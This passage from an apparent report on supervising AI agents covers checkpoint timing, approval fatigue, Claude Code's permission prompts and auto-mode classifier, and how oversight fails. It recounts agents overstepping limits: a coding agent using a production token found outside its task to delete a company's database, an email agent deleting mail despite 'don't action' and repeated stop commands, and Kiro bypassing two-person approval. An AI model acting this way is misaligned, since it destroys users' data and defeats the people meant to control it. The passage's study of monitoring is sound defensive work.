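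The formula also counts only time. If the room is non-refundable, redoing the step costs money, and some actions cannot be redone at all. Zhou and colleagues propose including such losses in future versions and requiring checks before high-stakes actions. Magentic-UI already requires some checks of this kind. Mozannar and colleagues had its developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The user must approve actions that are always irreversible but not those that never are, and a language model decides whether the rest need approval. Six of the 12 people who tried it thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a cart, while several wanted to approve payments.

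### An experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule by having 48 people from a university community supervise simulated agents. The simulation held the agents' speed and mistakes constant so that the two ways of checking could be compared fairly. The tasks were shopping (8 steps, with an assumed reliability of 87.5% per step), image editing (12 steps, 91%) and *Overcooked* (16 steps, 93%). The planted errors came from failures of real agents, such as fetching a tomato instead of an onion.

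Each participant did every type of task twice, once with the program's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The two trials had different content but an error in the same position. Each participant also did one trial without an error, so that they could not assume every trial had one.

Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. It fell by 17.44% for shopping, 15.64% for *Overcooked* and 7.46% for image editing. People confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider. They also spent 17% less time on diagnosis and 22% less on redoing work.

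Most of the benefit came from early errors:

| Position of the error | Change in time with intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| Early | about 29% less |
| Middle | about 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

The overall saving therefore depends on where the researchers planted the errors. It also depends on the comparison, since no group checked every step or checked at random points. Those schedules appear only in the simulations.

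Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks, seven preferred one check at the end, and two had no preference. Some wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed easy, such as shopping, although agents often failed at them. When asked whether intermediate checks reduced errors, 81% agreed, but the experiment reports only times and preferences, with no catch rate to confirm this. Six of every seven trials contained an error, which gave participants much more reason to look carefully than someone supervising an agent that fails once in a thousand bookings.

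### What changes when people miss errors

The formula assumes that a person who checks the work always recognises an error, but the studies in the previous section showed that people often don't.

In 1,000 runs of the two-step plan, with each step 80% reliable, the room is wrong in 200 runs and the ride is the first error in another 160. A single final check that catches 90% of these 360 first errors would miss 36.

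If the user checks after each step, the number depends on whether the second check can still reveal a mistake in the room. If it can, and the two checks are independent, the user has two chances to catch the mistake. The user has only one chance if they treat the room as settled after confirming it, which is the case the formula describes.

| Checks | Catch rate per check | Errors missed if the second check covers both steps | Errors missed if confirmed steps count as settled |
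|---|---|---|---|
| One at the end | 90% | 36 | 36 |
| One after each step | 90% | 18 | 36 |
| One after each step | 70% | 66 | 108 |

At best, the extra check halves the number of missed errors. But if more frequent checks make people less attentive and the catch rate falls to 70%, more errors get through than with one careful check. Even when the second check covers both steps, the extra check helps only if the catch rate stays above about 82%. It is also generous to assume that the checks are independent, since a person who has overlooked a date once may well overlook it again.

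Supervision can look more efficient when it misses errors. If the user catches only half of the errors at a single final check, the expected time in the example falls from 2.95 units to 1.83 because nobody spends time repairing the missed errors. But about 21% of the finished plans would be wrong. A schedule that saves time may therefore catch more errors or fewer.

Zhang and Rosewarne (2026) point out in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* that methods for deciding when a program should hand a case to a person usually assume that the person's performance never changes. Their method allows for it to decline as workload increases.

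Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied the idea to 125 actions that a coding agent might take. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, but after a set number of reviews, its reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When the decline began after 25 reviews, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. Turan stresses that this pattern follows from the assumed decline and that no people took part, so the 64% doesn't indicate how many actions a real product should send for review.

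An agent may also need to send more cases to human reviewers when those reviewers are less reliable. In the deployment model in *READY or Not* (2026), lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points. At the 80% rate, no policy that left any cases to the agent could meet a reliability target above 77.5%.

### Agents that decide when to ask

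An agent can decide for itself when to consult a person instead of stopping on a schedule. Magentic-UI's instructions tell it to ask when a task is unclear, or for help when its other attempts have failed. Mozannar and colleagues tested it with the simulated user described in the previous section, which had solution plans, and with another that had no extra information but used a stronger language model than the agent's. With the second, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 42.6%, although the agent asked for help in only 4.3% of tasks.

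Most of this gain probably came from the simulated user commenting on the agent's plan at the start and supplying an answer whenever the agent produced none. The agent's requests for help could explain at most 4.3 of the 12.3 points, even if every request had turned a failure into a success.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), from the company Scale AI, is a more direct test. It uses 300 programming and database tasks that leading models could already solve, with three to five pieces of information removed or obscured in each. In one task, the agent must count the "quick pit stops" in a set of racing data without being told what "quick" means. The agent can question a simulated colleague, who reveals a missing fact only if the question is about it. The benchmark includes only tasks that are almost impossible to solve without asking.

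The benchmark penalises both silence and pestering. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, and *recall* is the share of the gaps it asks about. The two combine into one score:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that covers 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, with a precision of 8%, scores only 14.5%.

In tests in April 2026, four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for it. In software engineering, they solved 67% to 85% with all the information and 1% to 9% when they had to ask. The GPT models rarely asked and tended to act on wrong beliefs. Claude Opus 4.6 often recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, so a person reading that reasoning could have known when to step in.

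On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. One round of questions before the agent starts would therefore miss most of what it needs to ask.

Models have since improved a lot. On Scale Labs' current *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.67 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.33, compared with 38.33 for Claude Opus 4.6. These scores appear to be the percentage of tasks solved within three attempts. Training can teach the skill directly. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones, and it got better at asking and solved more tasks. Practice on database tasks also helped it with programming.

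Instructions can also make a large difference, but not equally for every agent. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents on the same tasks. Telling the agents firmly when and how to ask raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 7% to 53%, but Claude Code's only from 3% to 15%. According to The Decoder's account of data from Anthropic, Claude Code in ordinary use stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. But asking more often than people interrupt is a weak standard, and the comparison doesn't show whether the agent asks at the right moments.

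These tests all concern missing information, but an agent that knows every fact may still need permission, for example to delete a file permanently instead of moving it to the trash. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios of this kind in two forms. In one, the model judged a proposed action and could choose to ask the user first, while in the other it had to carry out the task with tools. Every model asked less often when it was acting. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the most extreme case, asked in 47.5% of its judgements but only 4.2% of its tasks.

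The two forms differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear, but the result is a reason not to judge an agent's caution by its answers to hypothetical questions. The three models that Pochampally tested did far better when a written policy settled whether to ask, deciding correctly at least 97% of the time.

An agent that asks only when it notices a problem would not stop at the date-line booking. It has the arrival date and the hotel date, so no information is missing, and the user has already told it to book a room. Requiring approval before any non-refundable payment would make it stop at the right moment, but the user would still have to notice that the room is reserved from Friday.

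## Permission prompts in a coding agent, and the automated check that replaced them

Anthropic has tested on a large scale whether people notice a dangerous action when Claude Code asks them to approve it, and has since automated most of the checking.

### A prompt before every command

Claude Code edits files and runs shell commands (instructions to the operating system) on a developer's computer. A command can be as harmless as listing the files in a folder or as serious as deleting a database. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the tool originally asked the user to approve every file change and shell command by default. This put a human in the loop almost as often as possible.

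It was also tiring. One developer in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the same study's survey, 107 practitioners described how they handle such requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they look more closely when a request would let the agent write, delete or gain extra privileges.

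Many users avoided the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written rules approving some shell commands in advance, and many of those rules let the agent run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Without an automated check, these users would often have had no check.

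### How auto mode decides what to block

Auto mode keeps a checkpoint before potentially harmful actions but puts a program there instead of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading files, go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, which the developer can review later, and actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
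2. Everything else goes to a *classifier*, here a language model that decides whether to allow or block an action. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the model looks at the action again and reasons before it decides.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user.
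5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Suppose a developer tells the agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated parallel versions of the project's code). The agent finds some on a shared server and tries to delete them. The classifier should block this, because the developer may have meant only the branches on their own computer, and colleagues may need the shared ones.

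Auto mode therefore replaces a human check with an automated one. The user becomes a human on the loop. If the user walks away, the agent has full autonomy with an automated safeguard until the classifier blocks it often enough that the prompts return. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although some configurations still started with manual approval.

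The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to sway the classifier towards a bad decision. When its engineers restored the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had gone too far. OpenAI's monitor, by contrast, caught far more cheating when it could read the model's reasoning. That monitor looked for signs of cheating, whereas Anthropic's classifier judges whether the user has authorised an action. An agent's sincere but mistaken belief that it has permission could help a monitor detect cheating but mislead a classifier that is judging authorisation.

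An early version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

### One dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

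Before changing the default, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured.

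They refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

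A person who reviewed every command alongside the classifier would have caught six dangerous commands that it missed, raising the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, that person would have to review about 175,000 commands to catch one more.

People stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have stopped about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so adding a second checker helped less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest.

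People also caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, which explains only a small part of the result. Had the testers kept up their early rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. Turan's simulated reviewer, described in the previous section, starts out catching everything, whereas these testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

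The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He would also like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, particularly about attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

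### Why other tests give different catch rates

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run for longer. The company also designed the comparison and chose how to report it. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be due to chance, but the test conditions may have widened it.

The testers had no stake in the code, so they would lose nothing by approving the deletion of a stranger's test files, while a developer might lose a week's work. They may also have assumed that nothing in a study environment could do real damage. But knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful than usual, so the net effect is hard to judge.

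The study also did not assign the number of earlier prompts at random. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start, or may have worked in a way that produced more prompts. A better test of fatigue would randomly assign testers to see the dangerous command after five or 50 prompts.

Anthropic's announcement also gives no false alarm rate for this experiment, and a catch rate means little without one. The early tests suggest that the classifier rarely blocks ordinary work, but those tests used different actions.

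People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 participants without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of these seven, compared with about 54% for an automated reviewer.

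A third group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. They had mostly chosen "ask me" as the rule, so they still had to make the decisions during the day. Participants in this group had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for those asked to approve every action, so fewer interruptions did not by themselves make people more careful.

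Yan's participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They saw at most 18 prompts and had all practised judging examples beforehand. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so careful checking often found one. The experiment shows that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention, though it does not establish that developers would catch 60% of dangerous commands in ordinary work.

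The classifier's 89% also depends on the test. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents ordinary but deliberately incomplete requests. In one, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that it may delete only the user's own. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the intended limits (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%). In two more rounds with the same 24 actions, it missed 10 and then 16. The checkers in rival products Codex and Qwen Code missed 93% and 80% of their own agents' out-of-scope actions.

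Most of these errors came from missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Once Yang and colleagues added the rule to the request, Claude Code's checker missed 2 of the 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked only 2% of permitted ones. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the rules visible to them, they attempted no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, the researchers took the rules from the answer key, whereas real users would have to think of them in advance.

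A user may know an unwritten rule, such as whose files the agent may delete. In Anthropic's experiment, that knowledge could not help, because each command was clearly dangerous and the tester had no files to protect. The six extra catches therefore probably understate how much an attentive user could help when an action looks harmless but is not what the user intended.

In the Auckland booking, for example, a classifier like Claude Code's would probably let the agent reserve the room from Friday because the user had asked for a room. If the arrival date appeared only in the flight confirmation, the classifier would not receive it. Auto mode guards mainly against destructive or unauthorised actions, and most ordinary mistakes don't fall into either category.

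### Approvals, plans and harm in ordinary use

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but the approval rate alone cannot show that. If only one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses every dangerous prompt and no others will approve 99.9%.

Users behave differently when Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, and reject 39% of plans. Some of this difference must come from the kind of question, since a user can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach but rarely has a reason to refuse permission to list files. Still, the figure shows that the same users will reject proposals when a checkpoint gives them a substantial decision to make. It doesn't show that they reject the right plans, and other studies have found that plausible plans can mislead people.

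Anthropic also looked for harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. All came from accounts that allow the company to use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

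These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so auto mode could still be worse overall. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety system flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto mode ones, the reported percentages would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions. Anthropic does not give the real flagging rates. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on riskier systems.

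Manual approval failed to prevent serious harm in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions, so the comparison is evidence that it does not prevent such harm reliably. The comparison is much weaker evidence that changing modes would reduce harm for any particular user.

### What experienced users do instead of approving

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, from before auto mode became the default, found that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is the period between the agent starting and stopping work, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

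The figures fit Anthropic's view that these users are still actively supervising, but an interruption doesn't always mean someone caught an error. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of cases). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more guidance.

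Supervision was also less common on harder tasks. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, people check the smallest share of actions in long tasks, where an early error can affect more later steps.

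### Vigilance and the ironies of automation

Engineers met this problem long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined factories and aircraft where machines did the routine work and a person stood by for emergencies. Designers considered people unreliable, so they automated what they could and left people the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Those were often the hardest tasks, and the operators now had less practice at them.

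Watching for rare faults was one of these leftover tasks. Bainbridge cites experiments by Mackworth, published in 1950, as evidence that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. She concludes that people cannot reliably monitor for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it.

Permission prompts, unlike a quiet display, require a response each time. Bainbridge considered a similar remedy, making operators write down instrument readings at intervals, but observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A developer can likewise click "approve" without taking in the command.

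Auto mode is close to the automatic alarm that Bainbridge recommended, and it has the problem she identified, that somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. An operator who has seen it work for months will not be watching closely. In Claude Code, repeated blocks bring the user back, but nothing alerts the user when the classifier wrongly allows a dangerous action. A user who does return may also have lost track of the work. Bainbridge describes operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the plant, but a developer who gets a prompt after two hours of unattended work has had no such preparation.

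Attention may decline over months as well as within a session. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of AI-written pull requests by 400 people. Reviewers approved 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about all code.

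Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they didn't measure the code's quality. The coding agents improved during those months, and better code should get more approvals and fewer comments. The median time between submission and review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which might mean that queues were longer or that reviewers gave the code more thought. The study shows that reviewers changed their behaviour, but not that they missed more errors.

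### Whether better design could restore the human check

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues accept much of Bainbridge's account but draw a different lesson than Anthropic does. They argue that current agents wear their supervisors down because developers design for the agent's speed and success and neglect what a person needs to judge its work. On this view, developers and employers should fix poor supervision, and replacing the supervisor does not fix it.

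Current prompts give this argument some support. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which tells the user little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. A short command can start a long script, so even a user who reads the prompt carefully may not know what they are approving.

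Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies besides the breaks, batch reviews and planted errors already mentioned. Reviewers could write down a decision before seeing what the agent recommends. At important moments, the interface could prompt them to state the assumption their approval depends on. Employers could track whether reviews get faster while approval rates stay the same, have people regularly do the work without AI, and bar anyone who benefits from quick approval from being the approver. They also warn of a feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training agents on those approvals will reward sounding confident.

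They expect the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions within a plan already under way. They also argue that better explanations would not solve the problem, because explanations still need an alert reader and can increase misplaced trust. The Magentic-UI experiments support this, since a clearer display left people more confident about the errors they had missed.

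Anthropic's experiment doesn't show which of these readings is right, because it tested people only with ordinary permission prompts. The catch rate was low even early in the sessions, which suggests that accumulated fatigue was not the only problem. Uninformative prompts are a plausible cause, as are the testers' lack of any stake and the habits they brought with them. Mitchell and colleagues list remedies but do not test them, and they acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to make them think harder. Researchers could measure the effect of more informative prompts by showing developers the same dangerous commands in two kinds of prompt, one with only the command and one that also states what it will delete or change.

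Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break or more training. Bainbridge, however, thought it a mistake to raise a machine's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the machine. The conflict may be smaller than it looks if reviewers learn afterwards which errors were planted, because they can then leave those errors out when judging the agent.

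Even with auto mode as the default, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This advice is compatible with its experiment, since a developer who reviews one important change a day has more time and reason to look than a tester on the fiftieth prompt. It still relies on the developer to recognise the error, and on someone to decide beforehand which changes are high-stakes. Willison prefers to restrict the data and tools an agent can reach, which limits the damage even when the classifier and the user both miss an error.

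## A deleted database and a deleted inbox

Researchers chose most of the errors in the experiments described so far, but the errors in two accidents in 2026 were unplanned. In one, an agent deleted a company's database and the owner found out only afterwards. In the other, the owner watched an agent empty her inbox and could not stop it. Neither owner published a complete log, so parts of both accounts rest on one person's word or on what the agent wrote afterwards.

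### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. In April 2026, it kept its data with a hosting company, Railway, and had an agent working in its *staging* environment, where developers test changes. Customers used a separate *production* system. The agent ran in Cursor, an AI coding tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The founder, Jer Crane, told the story a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and Tom's Hardware reported how it ended in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In the timeline below, a *token* is a secret string that lets a program give commands to a service, and a *volume* is a unit of storage, much like a disk.

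| Time | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | In staging, the agent meets a credential that does not match, and sets out to fix this by deleting a volume. | Crane |
| Next | It finds a token in a file unrelated to its task. | Crane; Abdelwahab confirms that the token was on the user's machine |
| Next | It guesses that the deletion will affect only staging. | The agent's explanation, quoted by Crane |
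| Next | It sends one deletion request, and Railway carries it out without asking for confirmation. | Crane and Abdelwahab |
| Nine seconds | The production data and its backups disappear. | Crane |
| Within ten minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive on X. | Crane |
| Saturday 25 April | Drivers arrive to collect cars, and the rental companies have no record of them. Crane restores a three-month-old backup and helps rebuild bookings from payments, calendars and emails. | Crane |
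| Monday 27 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data. | Crane, quoted by Tom's Hardware |

The guess about staging is the weakest entry. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed rules it had broken and said it had guessed instead of checking. A language model writes such a reply after the event, so the reply may not match what led to the action. Reasoning written before the deletion would be better evidence, but Crane did not publish any.

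Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane had created it to add and remove web addresses, and says every Railway token carries full powers, whatever it was created for. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest access available, but concedes that the choice was not obvious when creating a token. On either account, Crane did not know how much access the token gave.

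Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane cites Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the request made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. The recovery supports the claim that some copy survived, though Crane still had no answer about recovery 30 hours after the deletion.

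Crane reports that Railway's chief executive first replied that the deletion should not have been possible and added, "We have evals for this." Evals are automated tests of how an AI system behaves. Whatever its tests covered, Railway had not closed the route that allowed the deletion.

### Which checkpoint could have stopped the deletion

Someone watching the agent would have had the best chance to step in before the request, when the agent went looking for a token outside its task. Once the agent had sent the request, closing Cursor would probably not have cancelled it. Nine seconds is also very little time to read a command, find out which volume it refers to and react.

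An approval prompt would have removed the time pressure. Crane does not say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. If it had asked, the user would have seen a web request containing the word `volumeDelete` and a volume number beginning 3d2c42fb, but nothing showing that this was production data. A careful user could still have refused, because the task did not require deleting anything. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, and this one would have looked less alarming to anyone who thought the agent was confined to staging. An automated check like the one Claude Code now uses might have blocked it.

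A token with narrower permissions would have made the request fail without anyone having to notice it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many people on X blamed PocketOS for giving an agent critical work. That criticism is partly fair, but Crane had given the agent work in staging. The separation between staging and production failed because the agent could access a key to production.

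The surest remedy was a delay that Railway already used on its website. When a person deleted a volume there, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing the data, so the person could change their mind. Requests sent by a program got no such delay. Eleven days before the PocketOS accident, another customer had lost a volume. In *Postgress volume lost*, a 2026 thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained that such deletions were permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website.

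A delay differs from a prompt because it lets people judge the action by its effects. Before the deletion, somebody would have had to work out what 3d2c42fb was. Afterwards the error was obvious, and Crane asked for help within ten minutes. With a 48-hour window, Crane could have reversed the deletion that afternoon, although the service might still have gone down for a while.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions requested by programs can now be undone within the same 48 hours. Crane had asked for a stricter safeguard, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent by text message. Crane also suggests requiring the volume's name to be typed, but this would be a weaker barrier because an agent can type the name itself.

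A delay helps only if somebody notices the loss in time and the agent cannot bypass the delay. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's temporary files. The agent deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. A delay also doesn't help with payments or emails unless the service holds them before sending them.

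### The inbox that was larger than the test

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. She was using OpenClaw, which Fortune (2026) describes as an autonomous agent that can clear an inbox, manage a calendar and check its user in for flights. It ran on a Mac mini, and she messaged it from her phone.

The agent had worked on a small test inbox for weeks before Yue gave it her real one. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her posts of 23 February and a screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times. It kept running commands, and a comment in one described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not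 on a list to keep. Yue ran to the computer and shut down the agent's processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

The screenshot supports the sequence of messages and commands, but the explanation is Yue's own. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task fills that space, the agent's software replaces older text with a shorter version, a process called *compaction*. Yue says her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that her instruction to wait got lost as a result.

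That would explain why the agent did not wait, but it would not fully explain why the agent began deleting when Yue had asked for suggestions. She had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. She wrote that she might have missed one, and that she had not yet worked out why this happened.

If Yue's account is right, the weeks of testing could not have revealed the problem, because the test inbox was too small to cause compaction. A longer test would not have helped, as it would with a trap that affects one booking in 10,000. She called the accident a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the arrangement had worked for so long.

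Yue was watching the steps and recognised the error at once, but she had no working way to stop the agent from where she was. About two days later, OpenClaw (2026) announced in its release notes a longer list of phrases that halt the agent, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which appear in Yue's messages. The notes, which do not mention her, suggest that the program had previously passed such phrases to the model as ordinary conversation. The new version still requires the phrase to stand alone, so her second attempt, "Stop don't do anything", might still have failed.

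### Approval rules in prompts and in software

Both agents had written instructions that should have stopped them. A language model reads such instructions as part of the text that comes before its next command. They make a forbidden command less likely, but if the model produces one anyway, nothing else prevents it from running. "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," Crane wrote, referring to the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

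Such a rule can disappear from the text, as Yue's seems to have done, or remain there and have no effect. In July 2025, according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's production database despite an explicit freeze on changes. A rule's wording may also fit the situation badly. The PocketOS agent afterwards quoted a rule against destructive "git commands", which act on a project's code history. Deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a git command, though any developer would understand that the same caution applies.

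When software enforces the rule, the model can only propose a command. A separate program checks the proposal against the owner's settings and, if they require approval, holds the command until the owner answers, even if the model has lost all its instructions.

OpenClaw had a feature like this. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a command runs on the user's machine only if the general policy, a list of permitted commands and, where required, the user's approval all allow it. OpenClaw had documented the feature by 20 January 2026, before Yue's accident. By default, the program then blocked any command that needed approval if it could not prompt the user. In the posts that Willison and Windows Central quote, Yue does not mention how she had configured the feature.

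If Yue had put her whole email program on the permitted list so that the agent could search without asking, the deletions might have gone through too. Requiring approval for every command might have produced so many prompts that she began approving them without reading. Read-only access to the mailbox would have suited her request better, since that was all the agent needed to make suggestions. She could have reviewed them in a single list and then granted permission to delete.

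Enforcement can also fail when an agent has a person's privileged access. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to certain production systems. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that in December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug and bypassed that requirement. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, which took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. The PocketOS token had a similar effect, since Railway treated the agent's request like one from PocketOS's own scripts.

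After the inbox accident, OpenClaw's agent apologised and saved a "hard rule" in its memory that it must show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. A saved rule may be harder to lose than a message in a long chat, but it still depends on the model following it.

### Two wider collections of failures

To look for patterns, Wang, Zhu and colleagues searched two public databases of AI incidents, which had 3,754 entries between them in June 2026. They kept 695 in which a deployed agent had caused a failure or harm while dealing with people. Two researchers sorted these into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could belong to more than one. They agreed well on the 139 incidents that both coded independently. In a sample of 280 entries that the search had passed over, 23 should have qualified, which suggests that it missed over 200 across the two databases.

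In 152 of the 695 incidents (22%), nobody noticed the error before it affected later steps or other people. In one of these, an agent from the company Lovable wrote an access check backwards, so that it blocked the people it should have admitted and vice versa. More than 170 applications went online with the fault.

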